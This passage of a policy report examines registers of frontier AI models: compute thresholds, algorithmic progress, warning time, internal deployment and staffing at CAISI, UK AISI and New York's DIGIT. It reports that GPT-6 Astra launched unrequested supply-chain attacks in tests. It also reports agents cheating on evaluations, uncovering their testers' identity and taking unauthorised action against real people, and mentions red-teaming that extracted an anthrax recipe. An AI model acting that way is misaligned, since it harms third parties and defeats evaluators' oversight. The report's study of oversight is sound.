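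The earliest notice gives officials almost nine months' warning, but at that point Tern can only describe its plans. By the time it can describe the model's abilities, most of those months have passed. McKernon and colleagues chose to wait for better information and put registration just before public deployment. A government could instead ask for two filings, a short one before training, which would take Tern almost no effort, and a fuller one before Tern's engineers start using the model in their ordinary work.

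Notice at the threshold works badly for runs that barely exceed it. If Tern planned a run of just over 10^26 FLOP, it would file on the day training ended. Larger clusters also shorten the warning. With 400,000 chips, Tern could finish the same 5 × 10^26 FLOP in 36 days, and notice given a month before training began would come 156 days before release instead of 265. Developers have so far tended to use extra chips for larger runs as well as faster ones, so training times may not fall this far soon.

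### What a compute figure can predict

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) describes three linked correlations. More compute tends to lower a model's loss, a measure of its errors in predicting data such as text. Models with lower loss tend to do better at practical tasks, and more capable models tend to pose greater risks. None of these correlations is exact, so compute is only a crude guide to risk.

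The link between loss and capability complicates early warning because gradual progress can look sudden. Suppose that breaking into a company's network takes 20 steps and an attacker has to get every one right. A model that succeeds at each step 90 per cent of the time completes 12 per cent of its attacks, while a successor that succeeds at each step 98 per cent of the time completes 67 per cent. An official who counted only completed attacks would see a large jump, although the success rate at each step had risen by only eight percentage points. Heim and Koessler give a similar explanation for apparent jumps on tests that accept only an exact answer. Officials could track individual steps instead, but they would need to choose the right ones in advance, and a compute figure can't help them do that.

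Compute also predicts general ability better than it predicts any particular dangerous skill. Researchers have found that larger models do worse than smaller ones on some tasks, although for some of those tasks the usual pattern returned with still more compute. Two models with the same training compute could differ a good deal in their skill at cyberattack if one was trained on much more computer code. Any resulting harm would depend on other factors too, such as how many people want to misuse the model and how well their targets can defend themselves. An official who learns that Tern is planning a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP can reasonably expect a stronger model, but she can't tell from that figure whether to call the people who protect the electricity grid or the people who watch for new pathogens.

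Critics have concluded that compute thresholds are the wrong tool. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, summarises the computer scientist Sara Hooker's argument that the relationship between compute and risk is unstable, and that risk doesn't always rise with compute. Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a poor measure of risk, but they want regulators to use it only as a first filter for models that deserve a closer look. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) similarly argues that a compute threshold should not determine whether a risky activity may go ahead, because compute is an even less direct measure of risk than capability is.

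If a bad proxy flags a harmless model, a licensing office may delay it for months, while a register only requires some paperwork from its developer. Registration has this advantage only for false alarms. Officials get no warning under either system of a dangerous model that stays below the threshold, and developers have found several ways to build strong models with less training compute.

### Stronger models from smaller runs

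OpenAI's GPT-5 is the best-known example. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, estimates in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) that OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, although GPT-5 was better at many useful tasks. Epoch attributes this to post-training. Until about September 2024, most developers used around a hundred times as much compute for the main run as for post-training. Then researchers found ways to make much better use of post-training, in which a model learns to reason through problems. Epoch roughly estimates that a developer could now get the same performance with a tenth of the compute in the main run.

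Epoch illustrates the saving with a model that costs $200 million to train and $2 million to post-train. With the new methods, a model with $20 million of training and the same $2 million of post-training would perform equally well. Heim and Koessler put the cost of 10^26 operations at about $70 million, using an optimistic rental price. At that price, training the first model takes about 2.9 × 10^26 operations and training the second about 3 × 10^25. The cheaper model would be below the American threshold and above the European one. These figures are illustrative, and GPT-5's actual compute could be above or below 10^26. But an official who ranked OpenAI's models by compute would have put GPT-5 below GPT-4.5, even though GPT-5 is more capable.

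Epoch AI thinks OpenAI chose the smaller run because it was under pressure from competitors, and applying the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have taken too long. A developer in a hurry may therefore prefer a smaller run with more post-training, even though that is when a government would most want notice. Epoch expected the next generation to use more compute again, because post-training had been growing too fast to stay cheap. One estimate is that developers could increase post-training tenfold every four months, which would raise its cost from $2 million to $200 million in eight months.

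That growth affects which compute a register should count. Heim and Koessler recommended counting only the main training run, because fine-tuning usually used about 1 per cent as much compute and developers repeat it too often to measure it each time. They made this recommendation knowing that post-training could improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. Their advice was sensible in early 2024, but following it now would leave out work that may soon use about as much compute as the main run. New York's decision to count fine-tuning and reinforcement learning therefore looks better.

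Distillation is harder to count. A developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, and the small model acquires some of the large one's ability with much less compute. Epoch AI asks whether the small model's total should then include the compute used to train the large one. The preamble to the European AI Act counts the compute used to generate artificial training data, but doesn't settle how much of the large model's own training to include. A register would probably list Tern's 5 × 10^26 FLOP model if Tern distilled it into a much smaller one, but it may have no record of a rival that distils Tern's model by collecting its answers through a customer account.

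Developers can also use more compute after training, by letting a model work on a problem for hours or try it a thousand times and keep the best attempt. Ord, in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), points out that this could make a model below the threshold as capable as models above it. The effect was limited when he wrote, because many of the techniques stopped helping beyond a certain amount of compute. As a possible fix, he suggests keeping the threshold at 10^26 FLOP for most models but setting a lower one, such as 10^24, for models that have been post-trained to benefit from long reasoning.

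Ansari found that none of the compute thresholds in the European Act, Biden's order and the British code of practice imposes a duty based on compute used after training. Ansari also rated twenty ways to monitor, verify or limit such use. Fifteen already have some commercial technology behind them, but none would be adequate against a capable state that runs the model itself. To learn how much compute Tern's engineers give the model each day, an office could start by asking Tern, and Tern's cloud providers could in principle confirm the answer.

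### How a threshold ages

Better algorithms weaken a fixed compute threshold even if nobody tries to avoid it. If developers need g times less compute each year to reach the same capability, then a capability that takes C FLOP today will take C/g^t FLOP in t years. If g is 3, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP now will take 10^26/9, or about 1.1 × 10^25, in two years. That is just over the European threshold of 10^25, and the requirement will fall below the threshold about a month later. Biden's order set its threshold at 10^26 in October 2023. At the same rate, a developer in autumn 2026 could use about 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP to match the capability that took 10^26 when the order was issued.

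The threefold figure is popular but far from certain. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates of between three- and fourfold a year, including a guess by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, gets only 1.6 when he holds the amount of data and the size of the model fixed. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looks for models that matched earlier ones with less compute. Its median is about tenfold a year, but the individual cases range from 2 to 400, and it calls the method quite unreliable. The highest figures come from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI. It draws a line through the models that reached each level of capability with the least compute. The differences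 matter a great deal after two years:

| Source | What it measures | Gain per year | Compute after two years for what takes 10^26 FLOP now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | Training at fixed data and model size | 1.6 times | 3.9 × 10^25 |
| Ho and colleagues, as MIRI summarises them | Main training runs, 2012 to 2023 | 3 times | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Models matching earlier ones, median | 10 times | 10^24 |
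| MIRI | Cheapest model at each level, 2023 to 2025, with post-training | 16 to 60 times | 2.8 × 10^22 to 3.9 × 10^23 |

Part of the disagreement is about what to count. MIRI's measure includes post-training, and probably also better data and whatever small models have learned from large ones, so it is a poor measure of algorithms alone. But it is closer to what an official wants to know, which is how little compute somebody will need to copy this year's best model. It is also the estimate with the least work behind it so far. For planning, 3 is probably too low, and relying on 60 would be unwise.

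The steady yearly rate may be misleading. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72 per cent of the measured gains (on a logarithmic scale, at 2023 levels of compute) to a single change, the move from an older kind of neural network to the transformer, the design behind current language models. The gains also depend on scale. At 10^16 FLOP, a decade of progress may have improved efficiency by only a factor of 20, compared with the 22,000 that Ho and colleagues estimated. If progress comes in a few large steps, a threshold might work well for years and then become too high within months of a single discovery.

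As the 10^26 FLOP threshold ages, it will probably still catch the first model with a dangerous new ability, because that model will usually come from a company that combines the newest algorithms with a very large training run. It is more likely to miss companies that catch up a year or two later. Officials will by then know that the ability exists, but they may not know who else has it. The delay can also be shorter; Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* warns that frontier capabilities are likely to be widely available, without restrictions, in less than a year.

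Lowering the threshold every year would catch more of these followers, but also many harmless models. Heim and Koessler note that the compute a dollar buys has doubled about every 2.1 years. If efficiency also triples each year, a capability that costs $70 million today will cost about $4 million in two years, and a threshold lowered to match would cover many small companies. There is also a case for raising the threshold if models of a given size turn out to be safe. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) recommends that lawmakers provide a way to change both the threshold's value and what it measures. For early warning, it may be sensible to combine a high compute threshold for notice before training with a separate duty to report dangerous abilities in a model of any size.

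### What people knew about Mythos Preview and Astra

Two models from 2026 show what officials could have gained from a register. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and at first gave it only to a limited group of organisations, because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had tested an early version in March, so at least one outside group had used the model at least a week before the announcement. Anthropic said at the time that it had been discussing the model's cyber abilities with US officials, but not when those discussions began. UK AISI published its own tests six days after the announcement.

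OpenAI first warned on 7 August 2026 that it could not rule out GPT-6 Astra reaching "critical", the highest level on its own scale of dangerous capability, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*. On 1 September, it confirmed in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached that level for cyberattack. It began to roll Astra out to selected customers on 3 September, so the public had 27 days' notice from the first warning and two days' notice from the confirmation.

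A register would probably have given the federal government more time in both cases, assuming both models passed 10^26 FLOP. That seems likely, although neither company has to tell the public. The quarterly notices that Commerce proposed in 2024 would have covered planned runs as well as current ones. Anthropic must have been training Mythos Preview, or at least planning to, by 15 January 2026, 82 days before its announcement. OpenAI's notice for Astra would very likely have been due by 15 April, 114 days before its first public warning and 141 days before the rollout.

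The notices themselves would not have been very informative. An official reading OpenAI's notice in April would have learned that the company was training another large model, which she would have guessed, and perhaps that it was larger than the last. She would not have learned that the model was about to become much better at cyberattack than at, say, chemistry, and OpenAI may not have known this either until it tested the model.

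UK AISI's tests revealed an increase in unrequested attacks between two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and the later GPT-6 Astra, that nobody could have inferred from the models' training compute. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that the institute tested a pre-release version of Astra with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. In 29.2 per cent of simulated runs, Astra carried out an attack that nobody had requested, on targets outside its assignment, by tampering with software the targets relied on. The figure for Sol was 6.3 per cent. The institute reported the increase on 28 September, 25 days after Astra's rollout began, though its staff had evidently been able to test the model before it began.

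So the register and the tests would have been useful at different times. American officials could have learned from an April notice when to ask for a test, which abilities to ask about and whom to ask. Under the proposed rule, the bureau could have asked OpenAI these questions, requested results again as training went on, and perhaps learned about the cyber abilities in June or July. This is speculative, because it assumes that someone at the bureau would have thought to ask. But it is more realistic than expecting an official to foresee the jump from a large number on a form.

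The time would have helped if defenders could use it. Software maintainers need weeks to fix a serious flaw and often longer to get every customer to install the fix, so 27 days is short for anyone who first heard of Astra on 7 August. Models also follow one another quickly. By 17 November, Epoch AI had published tests of a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

### Models at work inside the company

OpenAI's August warning also came too late because its staff had evidently been using Astra already. When it gave the warning, the company paused internal work with the model that did not meet its stronger controls. Anthropic has said that its staff used Mythos Preview widely in the later stages of its development. Because most current duties begin at release, a government that knows a lot about every publicly available model can still know very little about a stronger one that is already writing its developer's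 code.

Charnock and colleagues are most concerned about what they call privileged tasks, such as AI research, producing training data, evaluating models and maintaining the company's core systems. A model doing these tasks could cause harm even if it were never released to customers. If it had acquired bad aims, or an intruder had tampered with it, it could distort safety research, leave weaknesses in code or corrupt the data for the next model. Agents that a developer is still testing can also reach other people's systems, as OpenAI's did in July 2026. Before a public release, there may be only the developer's staff and a few invited testers looking for faults in a model, compared with thousands of outsiders afterwards.

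Internal use can also speed up the next jump. Anthropic reported that its staff were on average four times as productive with Mythos Preview. Research didn't necessarily go four times as fast, since experiments still take time to run. But if a model shortens the work on its successor by even a third, officials who base their forecasts on released models will expect the successor later than it arrives.

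A register of large training runs would also not cover most of what these companies do with their chips. Epoch AI found, from media reports, that OpenAI used most of its 2024 compute for experiments rather than for final training runs or serving customers. Developers find better algorithms through these experiments, each of which may use far less than 10^26 FLOP. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. A $500 million training run, about what Epoch thinks xAI's Grok 4 cost, would be only about a twentieth of that.

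Charnock and colleagues propose questions about internal models in four areas:

- capabilities, including how the internal model differs from public ones and how much of the company's internal computing it uses;
- usage, including its tasks and how long it works without human direction;
- safety measures, including how the company monitors the model and whether anyone has tried to get past the monitoring;
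- governance, including who has access, which uses are forbidden and what the company will do if the model misbehaves.

They would start with four questions that they think are easy to answer. What worrying behaviour does the company watch for, and how would it respond? Where do the internal model's abilities exceed those of public models? What safeguards are in place? What share of changes to the training process does a human expert review? The second question matters most for early warning. If Anthropic had answered it in March, a government would have known about the advance in cyberattack abilities while the model was still in-house.

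Developers would answer every 90 days, or sooner if their use of internal models changed significantly. The second condition would matter more than the first. In the earlier example, Tern's engineers use the new model for 60 days before its release, and that whole period could fall between two quarterly reports. But internal models change continually through further training, so there may be no obvious day on which a change becomes significant. Charnock and colleagues discuss a suggestion to require a new report when the company's published argument for the model's safety no longer holds, though the developer would still have to notice this and admit it.

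Outsiders can't easily check developers' reports. One argument is that developers have little incentive to mislead, because a written record could embarrass them later. That seems right about outright lies, but a company could still describe its safeguards too favorably. Giving outsiders access to a company's systems helps more. A METR researcher spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several new weaknesses. METR has since assessed the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together. These companies agreed to take part, but a government that relies on such work will learn least about developers that refuse.

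### Reports with more than a compute figure

Two proposals from 2024 would have given governments much more detailed information. One of them, *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues), divides the information by who should receive it. Only governments would get details of current and upcoming training runs, including a model's design, compute, data and training methods. Governments, other developers and independent experts would all get test results, reports of accidents and near misses, evidence of dangerous abilities and descriptions of safeguards. A developer could then check its own model for a new ability that a rival had reported, without learning how the rival trained its model.

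An appendix on cybersecurity shows how detailed such a report could be. A developer would list its hardware, cloud providers, data centre locations and known software flaws. It would also report signs that a model can find vulnerabilities, write malware or copy itself. An official who read such a report on Tern could make a fair guess at what was coming and whom to tell.

To encourage companies to take part, the scheme would share safety information only with developers that contributed some. In a voluntary version, developers might also pay a deposit that they got back over time for honest reporting. In a compulsory version, the law could protect companies from liability for what they report and punish those that misreport. Kolt and colleagues warn that a duty to disclose test results may discourage thorough testing, which a penalty can't easily fix.

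Their proposal leaves the timing of reports open. They ask whether a report should be due a certain number of days before or after deployment, or when a model reaches some level of capability, and whether governments should hear before other developers do. This is a serious omission for early warning, because the same test result could give defenders six months or no time at all, depending on when the government receives it.

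*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien and colleagues, 2024) concentrates on speed. Its proposal is modelled on the way security researchers report software flaws, privately and early, so that the maker can repair a flaw before criminals learn of it. A "finder", who might be a developer, an outside tester or a whistleblower, reports a dangerous ability to a government coordinator. The coordinator decides how serious it is and passes the report to "defenders", such as the agencies responsible for cyberattacks or disease, the developer itself and companies that run important systems. The proposal draws on interviews with 66 experts.

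They use an invented scenario to describe how this might work for a cyberattack. Partway through a training run, a developer's tests show that its model has become much better at breaking into critical infrastructure. The developer tells the coordinator, who tells the federal cybersecurity agency, which repeats the tests and alerts the National Security Council. Meanwhile, the developer tightens its security. Agencies then use the model to find flaws in power, water and other systems so that their owners can repair them. A year later, a hostile state has a similar model, but its attacks have little effect. Everything goes well in this scenario, but it shows what a government could do with a warning besides ordering the developer to stop.

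The plan works only if possible attackers either don't yet know that the ability exists or can't get hold of a model that has it. Both conditions become harder to maintain over time because of leaks, theft or other developers' progress. Publicity can help defenders, as Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview presumably did, but rivals also learn from it that such a model is possible. Defenders then have only until someone else builds or steals a comparable model.

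O'Brien and colleagues thought the reporting system under Biden's order was poorly suited to this work because Commerce could not share what it received with other agencies on the necessary scale, and no agency was clearly responsible for some of the newer risks, such as models that deceive people or act on their own. Several of the experts they interviewed also worried about a system that reacts only to sudden jumps. A model that gets slightly better at cyberattack every month may never trigger a report, so officials would eventually need to track small changes too. They could do so with a register that collected the same facts and test scores for each model.

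In a footnote, they suggest that developers might also report the projected capabilities of models they plan to train. This would address the main weakness of notice before training, which is that there is no model to test yet. Tern could report that it is planning a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP and thinks there is a 40 per cent chance the model will be able to complete the 20-step attack on its own. Its researchers know the data, the algorithms and the results of smaller experiments, so their forecast should be better than what an official could work out from compute. They would also have reasons to make it sound reassuring, but the office could compare each forecast with the later test results, and after a few models it would know how far to trust Tern's forecasts.

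## Does a register help a small agency choose its work and gain expertise?

Somebody has to check Tern's forecasts against later test results, and the agencies that test frontier models have few people who can. They can't examine every model closely, so they need a full list of models and a way to decide which to examine first. This is the triage argument for registration. Hadfield and colleagues also argued that the people who run a register will become experts.

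### Why an agency has to choose

The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes four experts at Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) trying to get a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax. The chatbot refused at first, but after they used a program to send it thousands of prompts, it gave them a list of equipment and a recipe. The institute's red team took about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT. Each effort tested only whether one model's safeguards would hold. Testers also want to know what the model could do without safeguards, and whether it behaves differently when it detects a test.

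Agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, take longer to examine. Sayash Kapoor, an AI researcher, told the Associated Press that testers used to look only at the end result, such as whether an agent had booked the right flight (*Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*, 2026). But an agent can book the right flight and still make a serious mistake along the way, so someone has to check every step.

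An agency could save effort by testing every model briefly, but brief tests can mislead. UK AISI warned in July that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). A model may need a lot of compute to work through a difficult cyberattack, so it looks weaker than it is if the tester stops it early.

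Suppose there are 20 models, 4 of them dangerous, and the agency can examine 5. Suppose also that a full examination always reveals a dangerous model. If the agency picks at random, it finds 5 × 4/20 = 1 dangerous model on average, and 28 per cent of the time it finds none. If it has a ranking with 3 of the 4 dangerous models in the top 5, it finds 3 by examining those 5. It would have to examine 15 models at random to find 3 on average, so using the ranking is as effective as tripling the staff.

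Now suppose that developers never registered 2 of the 4 dangerous models. The agency's list then has 18 models on it, and even with a perfect ranking the agency would find only 2 dangerous ones. Hiring more examiners wouldn't help, because the agency could examine all 18 and still miss the other 2. An agency therefore needs a complete list as well as a good ranking.

Informal lists of frontier developers leave companies out, even when the field is small. Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, counts roughly five frontier developers, and any official who reads the news could name them. Yet when Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reported in May that all five major frontier labs now gave CAISI early access to their models, its five were Google, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic. Meta was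 not included, although METR has assessed its internal models too.

There are more frontier models than companies developing them. Companies follow each model with a successor within months, and they also have internal versions that outsiders never see. An official may therefore know all the companies but not know which of their models to ask for.

### Ranking models by what developers file

New York's register will hold companies' names, owners and contacts, which are a poor basis for ranking models. Suppose the 20 models come from five companies with four models each. DIGIT's register would list the companies but not their models. An official who thought Tern the most advanced of the five could put its models first, but she would have no way to choose among them. She would also be ranking the companies by reputation, which she could do without the register.

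Knowing who owns Tern might help her with the narrower question of security. If a foreign government's fund has bought a stake, she may want to look early at how Tern guards its weights, though the stake doesn't show what the models can do. The contacts are probably the most useful part of the form for triage, because she can call Tern and ask about its newest model. Tern may not have to answer in any detail, but a company that has to deal with the office for years has some reason to be helpful.

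A slightly longer form would be much more useful. Suppose that, at four of the five companies, the newest model is the dangerous one. If the form asked only for each model's name and the date it finished training, the official could examine the newest model from each company and find all four. The pattern is less regular in practice, but a company's newest model is often its strongest, and a date is easy to file and hard to misstate for long.

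The form that McKernon and colleagues designed would let an official rank models better. She could start with models whose developers' own tests came close to a danger limit, then add those trained with unusually high compute or a lot of biological data. She could move a model up the list if its developer was about to publish the weights, or down if a competent outsider had already tested it.

Developers' own test results are the most informative of these facts and also the easiest to distort. A developer that does little testing has few results to report, so the official should treat sparse results as a reason to examine a model sooner. Developers may also learn how she ranks models and adjust what they file.

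One protection is to choose one of the models at random. In the example, the agency could examine the top 4 models on its ranking and pick the fifth at random from the other 16. If the 3 dangerous models are equally likely to be anywhere in the top 5, the agency would find an average of about 2.5 of them each round instead of 3. But over several rounds it would learn how often its ranking puts a dangerous model near the bottom, which it could not learn by always examining the top 5.

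A register adds little for models that anyone can download. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) didn't need one to examine two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. It found that they performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. AISI also assessed another open model, Kimi K3, with CAISI. Officials most need help with closed models that are not yet public. For those, New York's quarterly summaries on internal use are a better source than its register, although the summaries don't have to name the model.

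### Staff, money and workload

CAISI was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in the autumn of 2026, but most of the sources here use the older name. According to the Associated Press, it gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, spends. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, from the AI policy news site Transformer, counts about $15 million for 2026 by including half of a two-year government loan, which makes the British budget almost six times as large. The institute puts its own funding at £66 million a year, or roughly $88 million, so both ratios are about right.

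Transformer adds that UK AISI has more than three times CAISI's staff. The New York Times puts UK AISI's staff at roughly 100, so CAISI probably has about 30 employees. CAISI's number could be somewhat higher, because UK AISI says it has over 100 technical staff alone.

With those few people, CAISI had completed more than 40 model assessments by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models. It had received $10 million in each of three fiscal years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. That is at most about $750,000 of regular funding per assessment, since the money also paid for other work. UK AISI has a larger budget and does more kinds of work. It tests new models, studies fraud, persuasion, safeguards and the systems companies use to monitor their own agents, and gives grants to outside researchers.

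There is less information about the other three agencies. An unofficial count on veda.ng, a personal website, puts the European AI Office at 125 people, only some of whom work on frontier models. They have to handle notices, read technical documents and, since August 2026, enforce the rules. California's Office of Emergency Services receives the summaries and incident reports that SB 53 requires, but it mainly deals with fires, floods and earthquakes. It has recruited at least one AI policy researcher. It is unclear how many others work on AI there, or how much the office spends on it.

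DIGIT got its first full-time employee in September 2026, about two months before its register opened. Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, reports that the hire, Marc Gilman, will be deputy director. Gilman is a technology lawyer who teaches compliance at Fordham and used to run compliance at an AI security company. Staff from the Department of Financial Services who know about cybersecurity and AI were already working on the Act, and WRFA, a New York radio station, reported that more full-time staff would join in the following weeks and months.

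If six developers register with DIGIT, they will send it 24 summaries a year, and one careful person could read them all. The public can also report suspected incidents to the office, and those reports might be more numerous. But DIGIT will have more trouble finding someone who can tell whether a developer's summary makes sense than finding time to read it.

New York's plain list of developers' names isn't enough to rank models, but it could still be useful. The state will bill the listed developers for the office's costs, and the office can use that money to hire people who can do the ranking.

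The Binghamton research centre will also help DIGIT review safety frameworks. The Paypers reports that the centre is backed by $55 million in donations and capital, equal to five and a half years of CAISI's regular funding, although some of it may be spent on buildings and equipment. The centre can study only what companies make public, so its researchers may be able to tell DIGIT whether a test was good, but not whether the company has left something out.

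### When the examiners fall behind

The consequences of a small staff are clearest in a plan that OpenAI published in June 2026. Under the plan, federal law would require CAISI to evaluate the most capable models before release. CAISI could recommend changes but not block a release, and if it missed a legal deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

Khan (2026) observes in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that this review would constrain developers only as far as CAISI has the capacity to carry it out. If developers submitted eight models in one quarter and CAISI could finish reviewing only five, developers could legally release the other three unexamined. The rule would be weakest in the busiest months, when progress might also be fastest. Khan suggests that a missed deadline should lead to a limited extension instead of automatic permission.

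Triage matters more under such a rule, because the agency would at least want the three unexamined models to be the least worrying ones. The same weakness is harder to see in a register. Under OpenAI's plan, a developer and CAISI would both know that an evaluation had not happened. But if an office stops reading what developers file, the register keeps growing, and nobody outside the office can tell that the filings go unread.

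Early notice can help a small staff plan its year. An official who knows in January that Tern and two rivals will all finish training in June can keep that month free and ask for early versions. But she can't write all the tests in those few months. CAISI and Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and tests, announced a partnership in February 2025, and FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reported the result in October 2026, twenty months later. The benchmark has 600 chemistry questions that experts chose and people with doctorates reviewed. The partners presumably didn't spend all that time on it, but Tern could reasonably give at most nine months' notice before release. An agency therefore needs to have its tests mostly ready before it hears of a model, and can use the notice to schedule them.

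More money would help only up to a point. A bill in Congress would give CAISI $20 million a year, and its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre will need closer to $100 million. At $750,000 each, $100 million would in theory pay for over 130 assessments a year. Khan thinks the limits at that level would be the shortage of experts, whom industry can pay far more, and the cost of setting up computers for classified work. She expects the tests themselves to be comparatively cheap to run, since using a model takes much less compute than training one. UK AISI's warning suggests that long cyber tests may cost more than she expects, but she is probably right that people are harder to get than chips.

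### Learning from filings, questions and tests

Hadfield and colleagues expected a registry's staff to become a nucleus of expertise. Whether that happens would depend on the staff's daily work, since officials could learn different things from reading filings, questioning developers and testing models.

An official who reads filings learns about whatever the form covers. At DIGIT, she will learn a lot about who owns AI companies. With McKernon and colleagues' longer form, she would learn over some years how compute, data and test scores changed together at each company, including details that companies never publish. This knowledge is valuable and hard for outsiders to get another way. But if Tern's test for biological weapons is bad, reading its scores every six months won't show her that.

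She could learn more by asking Tern why it stopped a test after an hour, or why a model that writes better code scored no higher at finding security flaws. The quarterly rule that Commerce proposed in 2024 would have let officials ask such questions. But someone who has never tested a model may not think of them, or may accept a poor answer. At UK AISI, the conversation usually starts from something the staff have found. They break a model's safeguards and show the company how. The company then tries to fix the problem and reports back, according to Xander Davies, who leads the red team.

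People who test models also discover things that no registration form covers. In 2026 UK AISI found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. An agent in a sealed test environment worked out the institute's name and the identity of a member of staff, even though the institute had taken steps to hide where the agent was. In another routine cyber test, agents took prolonged and unauthorised action against real people and organisations. The institute had to investigate why this happened, and it changed the security of its evaluations. Its staff must have learned a great deal from this.

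Testing experience also helps officials interpret what developers report. If Tern reports that its model failed a 20-step attack, an official who has run long cyber tests will ask how long Tern let it try. An official without that experience would probably take the failure as good news. So testers' expertise may do more to make a register useful than a register does to build expertise, which is the reverse of what Hadfield and colleagues had in mind.

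UK AISI became what is probably the strongest public group of AI testers without a compulsory register or any power to regulate. It started in November 2023 and had more than 30 technical researchers by May 2024. The New York Times reports that companies do not tell the institute's researchers how they train their top models, while the institute claims privileged access to companies' "development approaches". Both may be true if companies show the institute how they build safeguards but not how they train models.

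CAISI's experts didn't come from a filing office either. Transformer describes its technical talent as some of the strongest in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who used to lead model alignment work at OpenAI. A different bureau at Commerce collected the department's compulsory reports, but only for about a year, which was too short to show whether a group of experts would have formed there.

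Hadfield and colleagues' argument is stronger if the same people read the register and test the models. A register could give UK AISI information it seems to lack about the compute, data and training methods behind the models it examines. Its staff could then ask whether a model that is good at cyberattacks was trained on unusual data, or whether the next one is likely to be better. An office with confidential facts about frontier training might also attract researchers who could earn more elsewhere but would see only one company's work there.

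New York has so far kept the jobs apart. DIGIT's staff will read confidential summaries, and Binghamton's researchers will test public models. If DIGIT next hires mostly lawyers, it will become good at noticing missing or late filings. It would also need engineers to judge whether Tern's conclusions follow from its tests.

### People who leave, and where they go

CAISI lost two directors between April and July 2026. The first, Collin Burns, had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic. He moved across the country and gave up Anthropic shares to take the job, but the White House forced him out after four days, reportedly because of his ties to Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official, announced that he was leaving after three months, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. Arvind Raman, who runs the centre's parent institute, became acting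 director, and the centre still had no permanent head in November.

Changes of leadership don't necessarily destroy an agency's knowledge, and Transformer found that CAISI kept testing models much as before. CAISI may lose more if senior staff leave too. On 12 October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. They are perhaps its most experienced staff, and a tenth of the total if CAISI has about 30 people. They may have more influence at the White House, because CAISI had little part in the government's decisions about Anthropic's models earlier in the year. Critics quoted by the Associated Press fear that the White House could alter or mute CAISI's findings.

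Both governments also expect experts to leave. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told Congress that CAISI should recruit talented people for "tours of duty", and some staff at UK AISI use the same phrase for their jobs. Below its senior leaders, UK AISI pays at most £145,000 a year, and many of its staff turned down packages worth millions of dollars. If everyone stays for two years, half the staff at any time have been there for less than a year, and none of them were there when a filing from three years ago arrived.

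A register is more useful to an agency with high staff turnover than to one whose staff stay for twenty years, because the records remain when people leave. A newcomer at CAISI could read what Tern forecast for its last four models and how each turned out. But the form would leave out much of what her predecessor knew, such as which answers had seemed evasive and which tests the models had learned to cheat on. The agency would have to keep notes on its questions and tests with the filings, and give newcomers time to read them.

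Recruiting from companies brings in knowledge that an agency could take years to build. UK AISI's leaders include people who held senior posts at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after he joined, when the company was worth about $4 billion. As of May 2026, Anthropic could soon be worth $900 billion. Few people would give up a gain that large, so a government that requires candidates to sell their stakes will often fail to recruit them.

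*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) gives California detailed advice on carrying out SB 53, including how to sort incident reports. One of its thirteen authors, Michael Chen, has since joined the state's Office of Emergency Services, which has to sort those reports. Another, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, now works at Anthropic and is one of the three people who proposed the national registry in 2023.

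Khan thinks some movement of staff between the companies and their regulator is close to unavoidable, because very few people outside the companies have the necessary experience. She recommends that officials stay out of decisions about former employers and wait before joining a company they have overseen. Such rules matter more when filings are confidential, because an official who has read the training plans of six rivals would be valuable to any of them and could hardly forget what she had read. But if the rules are too strict, the agency may be unable to recruit anyone who understands the plans.

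Small agencies could make up for some of their losses by learning from one another. DIGIT and California's emergency office don't need their own teams of hackers if they can read CAISI's findings. But in June 2026, seven months before New York's law takes effect, the Trump administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments.

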